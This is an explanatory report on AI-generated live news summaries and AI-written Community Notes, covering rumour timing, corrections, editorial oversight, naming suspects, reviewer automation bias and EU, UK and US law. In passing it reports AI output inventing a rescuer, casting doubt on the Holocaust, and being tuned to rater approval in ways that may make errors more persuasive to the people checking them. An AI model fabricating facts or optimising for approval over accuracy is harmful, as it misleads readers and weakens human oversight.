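The toolkit criticizes Perplexity's tone in writing that Donald Trump was "not only starting a trade war" but had already escalated it. Overconfidence in a live summary often comes from the verb. For example, "tore through" in the Eastport summary describes damage that no post had established.

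The toolkit grades a single answer at a single moment. It has criteria for outdated information and muddled chronology, but none for when to publish a developing story or how to correct it.

### What a delay gains and costs

Waiting sometimes settles a claim, but it can take hours. For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2016), Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues tracked 330 Twitter conversations about rumors, known as the PHEME data. The rumors came from nine events in 2014 and 2015, including the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings crash. Journalists on the team decided whether each rumor proved true or false and looked for the tweet that settled it. Rumors that proved true accounted for 159 conversations, rumors that proved false for 68, and rumors that remained unverified for 103.

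The median true rumor took about two hours to settle, and the median false one took more than 14 hours. These times come from the 129 cases in which the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumor. The team chose rumors that people were already retweeting, so obscure ones may follow a different pattern.

A short pause would therefore do little to let events settle the question, but it would give the software time to search for older copies of a picture, count independent sources and perhaps hear back from a witness. It would also keep the summary from appearing while unsettled claims are spreading fastest. Zubiaga and colleagues found that retweets of early, unsettled claims peaked within minutes and faded in less than 20 minutes. Early tweets that supported a rumor got the most retweets, and denials got the fewest.

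The figures also suggest that a summary should express more doubt about a claim as it ages. Among the rumors that proved true or false, 70 percent were true. After two hours, about half of the true ones would have been settled. If none of the false ones had been, the true share of those still open would have fallen to about 54 percent. Most true rumors were settled within five hours. If "most" means 90 percent, true rumors would have made up at most about a third of those still open by then. This estimate leaves out rumors that were never settled and applies the timing of 129 cases to all the others, so the decline matters more than the exact percentages. A summary that calls a claim "unconfirmed" at noon should call it "still unconfirmed after five hours" at five o'clock, or remove it.

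Delay does the most harm when people nearby could act on the information. Suppose a post reports a gas cloud drifting toward a school, and a late warning would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Publishing is then worthwhile if the odds that the claim is true are better than 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. In the earlier worked example, a single first-hand post raised the probability to 31 percent, far above that threshold. A death toll from the same event is not urgent in this way, because learning it ten minutes sooner would not help anyone escape.

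False alarms also do harm, as Hawaii's missile warning showed, and after several of them people may ignore the next warning. A summarizer with a single report of a gas cloud should alert the emergency services and an editor immediately. If it publishes anything before they answer, it should attribute the report to one person, mark it unconfirmed and link to the fire department's account. It should not invent safety instructions.

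So the summarizer should decide separately when to publish each claim. In Eastport it could report the explosion and the police order immediately, and hold back claims about the cause and the deaths. This delays the summary very little, and a cautious first version gives people something better than rumor to read during the busiest 20 minutes.

### Correcting a published summary

A live summary needs a log of its versions, because readers otherwise have no way to tell what changed. X's sample story about Nebius has the time of its last update but no earlier wording. The changes could have been new share prices or the removal of a false claim. A log for Eastport might look like this:

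| Time | Change | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:15 p.m. | First version | – | – |
| 8:40 p.m. | Removed the smell of gas | The resident wrote that it came from a neighbor's barbecue | Correction |
| 9:05 p.m. | Added two injured people | The fire department announced the number | Update |
| 9:20 p.m. | Changed "six people" to "four people" | Two of the six posts were copies | Correction |

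An update adds new information, while a correction tells readers that something they may have read was wrong or has lost its support. Software can make the 8:40 correction quickly only if it stores each claim with the posts that support it. It can then find every sentence that relied on the resident and discount the 200 accounts that repeated her guess.

A deleted post is harder to interpret than a withdrawn claim. The author may have deleted it after realizing it was wrong or because strangers were sending threats, or the platform may have suspended the account. The summarizer should treat a deletion as a reason to check the claim again. If the post was the only first-hand support, the summarizer should remove the claim at once, since readers can no longer examine the evidence. If other witnesses support the claim, it can stay with an updated count of witnesses. Either way, the summarizer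 should stop quoting or naming the person who deleted the post, and the public log shouldn't repeat their words.

Readers who saw the earlier text also need to be told about serious corrections, because few people return to a summary they have already read. X already notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post when a Community Note later appears on it. News agencies tell customers to stop using a seriously flawed story, and Wikipedia keeps a public history of each article's versions. A platform could notify everyone who opened or shared a summary with a serious error, and place the correction at the top for anyone else who returns to the topic. Developers who download stories through X's interface would need an equivalent signal, or their copies would stay wrong.

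Corrections can also fail because users repeat the summarizer's claims. Once it has published that four people died in Eastport, users will post "four dead in Eastport", some without saying where they read it. If the summarizer then withdraws the claim, these posts can look like new evidence for it at the next refresh. The summarizer should keep a list of withdrawn claims and require new first-hand evidence before restoring one.

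## Which decisions need a human editor?

There are two reasons to keep a human editor. The first is that software still makes mistakes a careful journalist would catch, such as placing a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. This reason weakens as software improves, and it would disappear if a summarizer became more accurate than the people checking it. The second is that some decisions depend on values, and a person has to answer for those however good the software gets. Even if a summarizer could establish with certainty that a woman in a video had died, and what her name was, an editor would still have to decide whether to publish the name before the police had reached her parents.

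### Does a choice about values need a person?

Facts alone don't settle some decisions. According to *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, journalists are often not allowed to misrepresent who they are, while human rights researchers may adopt false personas online to protect themselves and others. The two professions disagree about when deception is acceptable, and better information about the profiles wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

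An editor can make these decisions in advance by setting rules for software to apply, rather than judging each case as it comes up. For example, an editor can decide that the summarizer will never name a child accused of a crime, and software can apply that rule days later.

The requirement that somebody "answer" for a decision also doesn't mean a human has to make it. Answering can mean explaining the decision, reversing it, or paying for the damage. A company can do all three for a fully automatic product, as an elevator manufacturer does for an elevator with no operator. The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a standard for online evidence, similarly lets investigators document their work automatically, but they must understand the software they use, and they or its developers must be able to explain it in court. The protocol is for people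 investigating international crimes, who have months rather than minutes. Still, to answer for naming someone, an operator must be able to explain why its summarizer named them.

The argument from values shows that people must set the rules and take responsibility for them. On that argument, an editor must decide at the moment of publication only when a rule written in advance would often give a bad answer and a later correction wouldn't undo the harm.

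### Naming people: Boston, 2013

On April 15, 2013, two bombs went off near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Three people died and 264 were injured. The next day, Reddit users opened a forum called r/findbostonbombers to look for the bombers in photos of the crowd. By April 17, more than 3,000 people had joined. The forum's rules banned naming suspects without evidence.

At 5:10 p.m. on Thursday, April 18, the FBI released pictures of two suspects and asked the public to help identify them, which set off widespread speculation (Starbird, 2014). Reddit users thought the younger suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, who was 22 and studied at Brown University. He had disappeared on March 16. WWNO's *The Anatomy Of A Reddit Rumor* (2013) describes a post that put photos of the two side by side. The moderators left the accusation up despite their own rule, and a woman who said she was a classmate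 tweeted that she saw the resemblance too.

Tripathi's family had set up a Facebook page, hoping he would see it and call home. KPBS (2013) reported that the page began to attract hateful messages that night and that the family took it down shortly after 10 p.m.

The rumor gained a supposed police source early on Friday, when people were listening to the Boston police scanner and posting what they heard on Reddit. At 2:42 a.m. a Twitter user praised the internet for passing a test of "be right, not first". A minute later he tweeted that Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. But as International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners* points out, this had never been on the scanner. Somebody had spelled out the surname Mulugeta over the radio, referring to a person with no connection to the bombing, and nobody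 had mentioned Tripathi. A BuzzFeed reporter then shared a tweet that named Tripathi as a suspect.

That morning the police temporarily took their scanner feed offline and warned people that reckless posts could endanger officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013). The FBI identified the bombers as brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi had died by suicide on March 16, a month before the attack, and his body was found in a river in Providence on April 23. Reddit apologized publicly.

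Professional editors made a similar mistake that week. On Thursday the *New York Post* ran a front-page photo of a 16-year-old and a 24-year-old at the marathon, with the headline "Bag Men" and a line saying that federal agents were seeking them. Amateur investigators had already circulated pictures of the two. Hours before the paper came out, both had gone to the police voluntarily, and officers had told them they weren't suspects, according to the ABA Journal's *NY Post settles defamation suit over 'Bag Men' headline*. They sued for defamation and the *Post* settled. CBS News' *Settlement Reached In New York Post 'Bag Men' Cover* reported that neither side would disclose the terms.

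At 3 a.m. that Friday, a live summarizer would have found many posts repeating a name, along with a photo comparison, a classmate's tweet and a claimed police source. The photo comparison and the classmate's tweet offered only a resemblance, and the police source was a tweet by someone who had been following the rumor. Software that traced the posts to their origins and looked for the police statement would have found nothing to support the name. Better accuracy could therefore have prevented this mistake, and the *Post*'s cover shows that having an editor doesn't guarantee accuracy.

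If the police had announced that they wanted to speak to Tripathi, a summary naming him would have been accurate, but his family would probably have received the same messages. Whether to publish his name is a question of values, but an editor can answer most such questions in advance with a rule that the summarizer never connects a private person with a crime unless the police or a court has publicly named them as a suspect and the software has opened that statement. Any exception goes to an editor. The rule would have blocked both Tripathi's name and the *Post*'s cover.

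Reddit's moderators had a similar rule and didn't enforce it. Software would be more consistent, because it can find most personal names in a draft. It would be more likely to miss a phrase like "a Brown student missing since March", which identifies one man without naming him. The rule also has to cover victims, whose families should be told first. It has to cover people praised in posts too, since Grok credited the Bondi Beach rescue to a man who seems never to have existed.

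In another case at Brown, after a shooting there in December 2025, influential accounts tried to link a student to the attack. The student described receiving "non-stop death threats", according to Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025). Police later identified a different man. Some of the accusers quietly deleted their posts, DiResta writes in *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine*. If an AI summarizer repeated such an accusation, the student could at least complain to an identifiable company.

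### Graphic pictures, witnesses and consent

The Online News Association's Social Newsgathering Ethics Code covers much of what a summarizer does with other people's posts. The code's founding supporters include the BBC, CNN and AFP. *Common ground*, the association's 2016 statement introducing the code, mentions the bombings in Brussels, Ankara and Lahore as reminders of how fast pictures spread from the scene of an attack.

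Under the Berkeley Protocol's principle of dignity, investigators may have to avoid showing the full extent of suffering when they don't need to. Software can often recognize blood or a body, but it can't determine from the picture whether showing it is necessary. For example, a video of police shooting an unarmed man may be the only evidence against the official account. A summarizer should therefore never display graphic material automatically, and an editor should decide whether a recording is important enough to show. Automatic screening can still reduce the number of disturbing videos that staff have to watch, which helps newsrooms follow the ONA code's guidance on protecting them.

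The code also covers harm to the people who supply the pictures. Newsrooms should consider their safety and emotional state, and whether a request for footage might encourage others to take risks. A summarizer can encourage risk-taking without contacting anyone. If it always features the video shot closest to a fire, people who want to appear in the summary will learn to move closer.

While an attacker is still in a building, a human editor should approve any detail about the people inside, ideally after speaking to the police. *Applying ethical principles to digital age investigation*, a chapter of the Verification Handbook, tells journalists to ask whether publishing would reveal a contributor's location or personal details. Software can remove coordinates and blur faces, but it is harder to prevent what the Berkeley Protocol calls the mosaic effect, in which harmless facts identify someone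 when combined. For example, a summary might mention a nurse hiding on the fourth floor, and a linked post might show the view from her window.

The ONA code sets a stricter standard for consent than most platforms follow. It calls for getting informed consent directly from the person who made the content, and for being open about where else the content will appear. A summarizer can't get consent from thousands of people for one paragraph. A workable compromise is to count and paraphrase public posts without asking, but to ask before quoting, naming or showing anyone. Software can send the request and record the answer, but an editor should decide whether to ask, because a person who has just escaped a burning building may agree without considering the consequences.

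Crediting a video also takes judgment that a rule can't always replace. Under the code, newsrooms should credit the video's owner, but only after considering what might happen to that person. In most countries a photographer who filmed a flood will want the credit, but crediting someone who filmed soldiers firing at a crowd could lead to that person's arrest.

### Denying rumors and publishing early

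A denial repeats the rumor to people who hadn't heard it. Suppose a summary reaches two million readers, of whom 20,000 already believe a false rumor, and the denial persuades every one of them. If 2 percent of the other readers later remember the rumor but forget the denial, the summary creates about 39,600 new believers. The 2 percent is invented, but the example shows that whether a denial is the best choice depends partly on how far the rumor has already spread, which software can measure.

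Whether to deny a rumor also depends on the harm it could cause. A claim that the tap water is poisoned may be worth denying when only a few thousand people have seen it, because some of them may stop drinking. But denying a claim that a named student is a bomber repeats the student's name. "Police have not named Sunil Tripathi" would have been accurate at 3 a.m. and would still have linked him to the attack. The summarizer can instead say "police have not named a suspect." An editor might make an exception if the person or their family asked for a public denial.

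Deciding whether to publish on incomplete evidence looks more like a calculation, and software can estimate one part of it, the odds that the claim is true. But a person has to choose how much more harmful a late warning would be than a false alarm. The threshold in the earlier gas cloud example assumed 20 times as harmful, and choosing 5 or 100 instead would change what people read. An editor can set such ratios in advance for common types of claim, but will have to decide cases that fit none of them.

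| Decision | What better software could settle | What an editor can set in advance | What needs an editor at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a suspect or victim | Whether officials have published the name | No private person's name without an official statement | Exceptions, and descriptions that point to one person |
| Showing graphic material | What the recording shows | Nothing graphic appears automatically | Whether the public needs to see it |
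| Exposing a witness | Whether a post contains a face, name or location | Report only the district | Details about people who are still in danger |
| Seeking consent | Who made the recording | Ask before quoting, naming or showing someone | Whether to contact a person in danger or shock |
| Denying a rumor | Whether it is false and how far it has spread | Never repeat an accusation against a private person | Dangerous rumors that few people have seen |
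| Publishing early | The odds that the claim is true | How much harm each kind of error would do | Claims that fit no existing category |

### A crowd in place of an editor

Community Notes hands the decision to volunteers. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too, but people still rate them. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the scoring. The software counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

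predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater usually is. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software works out from who has agreed with whom. If people on one side like a note and people on the other side don't, the product of the *f* terms accounts for the difference. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is high when people like the note regardless of viewpoint. To appear publicly, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between –0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several other tests.

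The software also penalizes notes with few ratings, as if each one started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If *k* people rate a note, and their ratings average *r* points above what their habits and viewpoints predict, then:

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* ÷ (*k* + 8.97)

A note with an average rating of 0.6 scores 0.32 after ten ratings and needs 18 to reach the required 0.40. With an average of 0.5, it needs 36. The requirement protects against a few friends pushing a note through, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte found that about a third of the waiting notes that passed every other core test had good enough ratings but too few of them. Only about 9 percent of notes ever appear, on average 26 hours after the post.

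The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, but agreement between people who usually disagree can still be a good sign of accuracy. Miller, Baxter and colleagues at X cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. Raters can check claims about vaccines against plenty of published research, though, and they have little to consult about what happened at a station ten minutes ago.

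*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that AI writers must pass before people see their notes. The tests cover a writer's latest 50 notes. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98 percent free of harassment or abuse. Another model predicts whether people will think the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these tests checks whether the notes are factually accurate. Writers whose notes do well with raters may then submit more, up to 500 a day.

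X's own AI writer, Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. It checks its drafts in several ways, including comparing pictures in the post with pictures in the cited sources. One of its two writing models was also specially trained on what raters previously found helpful. This training should make its notes clearer and more neutral, but it may also make its mistakes more persuasive to the people who are supposed to catch them.

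### What the raters' approval shows

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the best test of AI-written notes. Their system used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It published 1,614 notes on X from November 2025 through January 2026. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

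The AI notes got better ratings than human notes from all three political groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral raters and nearly the same among left-leaning ones, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The advantage was also modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post. The two ratings were equal 71 percent of the time, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8 percent of cases and the human note in 13.2 percent.

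The advantage was largest on health claims and conspiracy theories, and there was little or none on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker's system had no reverse image search or watermark detector, so adding those might help. But it did worst at judging whether content was AI-generated, which is a question that live footage often raises.

These results show that raters found the notes helpful, but nobody independently checked whether the notes were true. Raters' reasons suggest that the AI notes' advantage didn't come from accuracy. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources and neutral language, and less likely to call them argumentative. Among ratings that were at least partly negative, raters marked 24.0 percent of AI notes and 22.6 percent of human notes as incorrect, a difference small enough to be chance. They called 36.6 percent of AI notes unnecessary,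 often because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion, compared with 25.7 percent of human notes.

The AI notes also tended to come late. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, and when a post had both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this gap mainly to timing, because later notes collect fewer ratings.

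R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* seems to contradict this. In seven months of data on all AI writers, X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes. But R Street compared notes on different posts. AI writers choose from posts where users want a note, while people can write about anything, including posts that few raters will see. Li and Bakker's comparison is therefore better evidence about the notes themselves. R Street also found that more than 70 percent of AI notes got no verdict from raters. The rest took a median of 6.0 hours to get one, almost the same as human notes at 6.3, so writing notes faster helps little while people still have to rate them.

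### How well do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Raters do catch some AI errors. The Tow Center analyzed eight AI note writers for CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) and found notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term. Raters kept those notes from appearing. Note quality varied a lot among the AI writers. Well over three-quarters of all notes written since September, by people or AI, still had no rating.

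An editor's approval protects readers only if unapproved drafts stay private. In October 2025, an AI writer drafted a note saying that an MSNBC video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC established that the video was new. Raters never approved the note, but before they had finished rating it, people who could see the draft shared screenshots, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted.

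Raters can also approve a mistake, as they did with the Community Note on Ro Khanna's football photo. They could easily confirm the watermark the note cited, but needed more thought to see that the note drew a faulty conclusion from it.

People can improve AI drafts when enough of them take part. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Revisions tended to raise the notes' scores, especially when somebody had challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The study measured improvement by raters' approval, so it doesn't show how many factual errors people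 removed.

Medicine has better evidence on errors that reviewers miss, because researchers can compare decisions with a known diagnosis. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne gave 27 radiologists mammograms to read, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 45 percent of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion were right about 20 percent of the time. The researchers had planted the errors, and reading mammograms differs from checking news posts, but an editor who sees a fluent summary before any evidence is in much the same position as those radiologists.

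Newsrooms mostly use software to prepare evidence and leave the verdict to a journalist. AFP, for example, helps develop the InVID plugin for searching video frames. AP's 2023 rules on generative AI require staff to treat its output as unvetted source material, so a journalist has to check it. At BBC Verify, journalists work with satellite images, data analysis and forensic tools. Reuters is a partial exception, since its Tracer system sent clients disaster headlines that no person had checked.

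Human verification has its own biases. Researchers at Cardiff University found in 2025 that governments, their militaries and official agencies made up well over three-quarters of the main corroborating sources in BBC Verify's live coverage, while eyewitnesses appeared comparatively rarely. A summarizer trained on such editorial decisions might repeat fewer rumors but also give more weight to official claims.

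### When editors can't read everything

The strongest practical objection to human review is the number of summaries. Suppose a platform publishes 5,000 a day and updates each one enough to produce six versions. At five minutes per version, checking all 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts every day. Tired editors working at that pace would approve most of what they saw. The delay would also hurt people who need the information, and the *Post*'s cover shows that a false accusation might still reach readers.

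The platform can reduce the work by reviewing only risky versions. If 3 percent of them need an editor's decision, that leaves 900 a day. Even at 20 minutes each, they would take 300 hours a day, or about 38 shifts. That would require a large newsroom, but a major platform could afford it. Simple triggers would work better than a model's own estimate of harm, since GPT-5.1 matched human harm ratings for only 72 percent of false claims. A version could go to an editor if it names a private person, accuses someone of a crime, or involves a child, a death or a continuing attack.

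Reviewing summaries only once they become popular would be cheaper, but it would come too late to protect some people. The Tripathi family took down their page around 10 p.m., nearly five hours before the tweet that spread the rumor most widely. Popularity is more useful for deciding which low-risk summaries to recheck, such as a false story about a celebrity's tastes.

Software can usually apply fixed rules about naming people without an editor. It withholds the name, publishes the rest, and refers the case to an editor only if somebody requests an exception. Readers go without the name for an hour or two, which seldom affects their safety. If they do need it, as when police are looking for a missing child, the police will usually have published it already.

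For some events, the safest choice is to publish no summary. During an ongoing hostage-taking or shooting, nearly every claim could endanger someone, and few posters know what is happening. The platform could instead link to the police and to news organizations with reporters there. But without a summary, people nearby may learn less about where the danger is, and some will turn to the rumors in the feed. An editor should therefore be able to publish a single confirmed warning, such as an order to stay indoors, while the summary is off.

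Under any of these arrangements, editors can still approve drafts without properly checking them. Showing them the evidence before the draft would help, since they would form their own view first. The operator can also test editors by occasionally inserting a draft it knows is wrong, blocked from publication, and counting how many approve it. If editors approve half of the planted errors, their approval of real drafts is much weaker evidence of accuracy than readers are likely to assume.

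## Which rules already apply, and who can enforce them?

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on AI and online platforms in the EU, the UK or the United States requires a company to verify a live summary before publishing it. The EU comes closest, with one law that requires a label on AI-written news that nobody has checked and another that requires the largest platforms to look for risks in their own products. British and American law mostly deals with what users post, and it is often unclear how it applies when the platform itself writes the text.

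### The EU's labeling rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires an organization that uses AI to write text informing the public on "matters of public interest" to disclose that AI produced it. This rule has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU postponed several other deadlines in the act that summer but not this one, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The only extension within Article 50 gave providers of older generative systems until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

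The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rule, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people could read it, whether or not they pay. Public interest covers politics, policing, public safety, health and much else, so a trending summary of an explosion would clearly qualify. The duty falls on whoever decides whether and how to use the AI system. That would be X for its Stories, but not a platform that only hosts AI text posted by its users.

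A publisher can omit the label under two conditions. First, people with relevant knowledge must have examined the substance of the text, including its facts, or a responsible editor must have had real control over it. Spell-checking, automated review and a quick approval don't count. Second, a person or company must take legal responsibility for publishing the text and make their contact details easy to find. If AI changes the substance of the text afterwards, the exception no longer applies.

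This is how the rule would probably apply to an explosion like the one in Eastport:

| Text | Label required? |
|---|---|
| A trending summary that no person has checked | Yes |
| The same summary after an editor has checked the facts, with a publisher taking responsibility | No |
| The checked summary after software adds a casualty count | Yes, unless an editor checks the new version |
| A chatbot's summary that only the person who asked can see | No, though the person must know they are using an AI system |
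| Grok's public reply under a post about the explosion | Unsettled, but probably yes |

The last case is unsettled because the guidelines exclude a chatbot's news summary only when the user alone can see it, and anyone can read Grok's replies on X. Few people see a typical reply, but the test in the guidelines is how many people could see it.

National authorities enforce the rule. The EU's AI Office can also enforce it when the company that built the underlying model uses that model to publish. Anyone can file a complaint. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

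Article 50's labeling rule gives platforms little reason to check their summaries. A permanent label costs almost nothing, while reviewing the riskiest summaries took about 38 editor shifts a day in the earlier example. A platform could publish a false report of a missile strike and still comply fully with the rule if the report had a clear AI label.

### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to civic discourse and public security, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A summarizer that regularly reported attacks that never happened would seem to pose such a risk. But Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, notes that "systemic risk" is a vague term and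 that it is often unclear whether a single incident can qualify.

X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none assessed Grok. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. A Commission official took a similar view when explaining how the EU would classify ChatGPT, saying that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, "as Grok is" (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

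The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on X in January 2026. It is focusing on sexualized images and other illegal content, but is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That question applies to Stories as much as to image editing, so a ruling against X could force the company to assess its summaries too. As of December 3, 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision.

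The Commission has questioned X about what Grok writes, but hasn't opened a formal case devoted to it. In July 2025, Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust, and Poland's digital minister asked for an investigation, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025). That September, the Commission sent X a request for information that covered Grok's antisemitic output, according to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online. Two months later it was in touch with X again about output it called "appalling", according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). All of this concerned hateful content, much of which is illegal in parts of the EU, whereas a mistaken report about a fire usually isn't illegal anywhere.

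An older and more relevant case, which the Commission opened in December 2023, covers X's measures against manipulated information, including Community Notes. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission extended the case in January 2026 to X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. That system affects which posts people see, and so perhaps which ones become popular enough to summarize.

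These duties will soon also apply to ChatGPT and Reddit. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit as a very large platform on August 31, 2026, and both must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Reddit's first risk assessment will be an early test of whether platforms assess AI products that draw on their users' posts, as Reddit Answers does.

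### What the UK's Online Safety Act leaves out

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. Ofcom (2026), the regulator, explains that a chatbot falls outside the act if it talks to one user at a time, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. Grok's answers can fall within the act when it searches the web or when users share them. It is less clear whether the act covers Stories, because X writes and publishes them itself and users don't have to search for them.

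Even if a summary is covered, the Online Safety Act's main duties concern illegal content and material harmful to children, which wouldn't include an honest mistake about a station fire. Knowingly sending a false message to cause harm is a crime in the UK, but a software error would rarely meet that test. Computer Weekly's *Government and Ofcom disagree about scope of Online Safety Act* reports that the government and Ofcom gave Parliament different answers in April 2025 about how far the act covers misinformation.

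A parliamentary committee investigated the riots of summer 2024, which followed false rumors about who had killed three girls in Southport. It concluded that the UK's Online Safety Act was "already out of date" on generative AI, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). The government rejected the committee's call for legislation covering generative AI, according to PoliticsHome's *More Southport-style attacks without action on misinformation, warns committee*.

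The government later partly changed its position on chatbots. In a 2026 letter to the House of Lords, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the two ministers acknowledged that the act applied unevenly to AI services and proposed a power to bring more of them under it. Parliament included such a power in a 2026 law. The power concerns illegal AI-generated content, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, so it would not cover a summary that is false but legal.

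### Who is the author under American law?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects a platform from being sued as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts on X that a neighbor is a murderer, the neighbor can generally sue the user but not X. The protection doesn't cover information that the platform itself helped to create, even in part. Live summaries are a hard case because the platform's AI writes the summary from users' posts.

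Villanueva discusses three earlier decisions with different outcomes. In *Dyroff*, a federal appeals court protected a site whose recommendations and notifications merely helped users communicate. In *Roommates.com*, the same court refused to protect a housing site for requiring users to answer discriminatory questions, but protected its open comment box. In *Henderson*, another appeals court allowed claims against a company accused of introducing errors when it processed public records. *Henderson* is the closest match, since a summarizer can also turn accurate material into a false statement.

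Grok itself created the accusation of vandalism in the Klay Thompson headline, for example, so X would have a weak claim to protection. X would have a better argument if hundreds of users had falsely accused him and Grok had repeated the accusation, especially if the summary attributed it to them.

Courts have started to draw this line for advertising. In March 2026, the court in *Bouck v. Meta* rejected the company's Section 230 defense because Meta's AI had allegedly helped write scam ads. In a similar case, *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads, and the same defense succeeded. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost anyway because federal securities law blocked their claims.

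Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson see courts becoming more reluctant to dismiss AI cases early under Section 230. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), turning users' posts into a new text blurs the line between publishing and creating. Stories does almost exactly this. Villanueva reports that, as of April 2026, no court had set a clear rule for a platform whose AI answers questions about posts on the same platform.

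The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against products that mislead consumers, regardless of who wrote the text. In 2025, it challenged a company's unsupported claims about the accuracy of its AI detector. Villanueva argues that a platform could similarly mislead people by presenting an unreliable chatbot as a way to check posts. The argument is weaker for X's summaries because X warns readers that Grok can make mistakes.

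### Suing over a false statement

Without Section 230's protection, a case can go ahead, but the person suing still has to prove defamation. The first major American case over AI output to reach judgment concerned ChatGPT's false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been sued for embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that Walters had proved neither defamation nor fault, according to the website AI Standard of Care. The judge gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. The journalist who received the answer also soon realized it was false and never published it.

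That reasoning may not help a live summarizer much. A trending summary appears as news to people who didn't ask for it, and some of them will believe it and pass it on. The closer American test is Wolf River Electric's 2025 suit against Google. The Minnesota solar company sued over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. Other disputes have ended without a ruling on these questions. For example, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 riot, and they settled in August 2025.

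In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim order forbidding xAI to repeat a false claim by Grok's account on X that taxes funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the account's post as xAI's own statement. This is the most relevant ruling for reply assistants, though it's only an interim decision by a lower court.

Even a plaintiff-friendly defamation law would not cover many of the errors described so far. The false headline about missiles hitting Tel Aviv defamed nobody who could easily sue. In the US, public figures like Thompson must also show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is hard to prove when no person read the paragraph before publication.

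### Voluntary standards

Journalists' organizations have written several voluntary standards for AI. In November 2023, Reporters Without Borders and 16 partner organizations published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism. Under its ten principles, people should keep making the important editorial decisions, news outlets remain responsible for everything they publish, and an independent party should evaluate AI systems before journalists use them. These principles would suit a live summarizer well, but the charter is addressed to journalists and news organizations.

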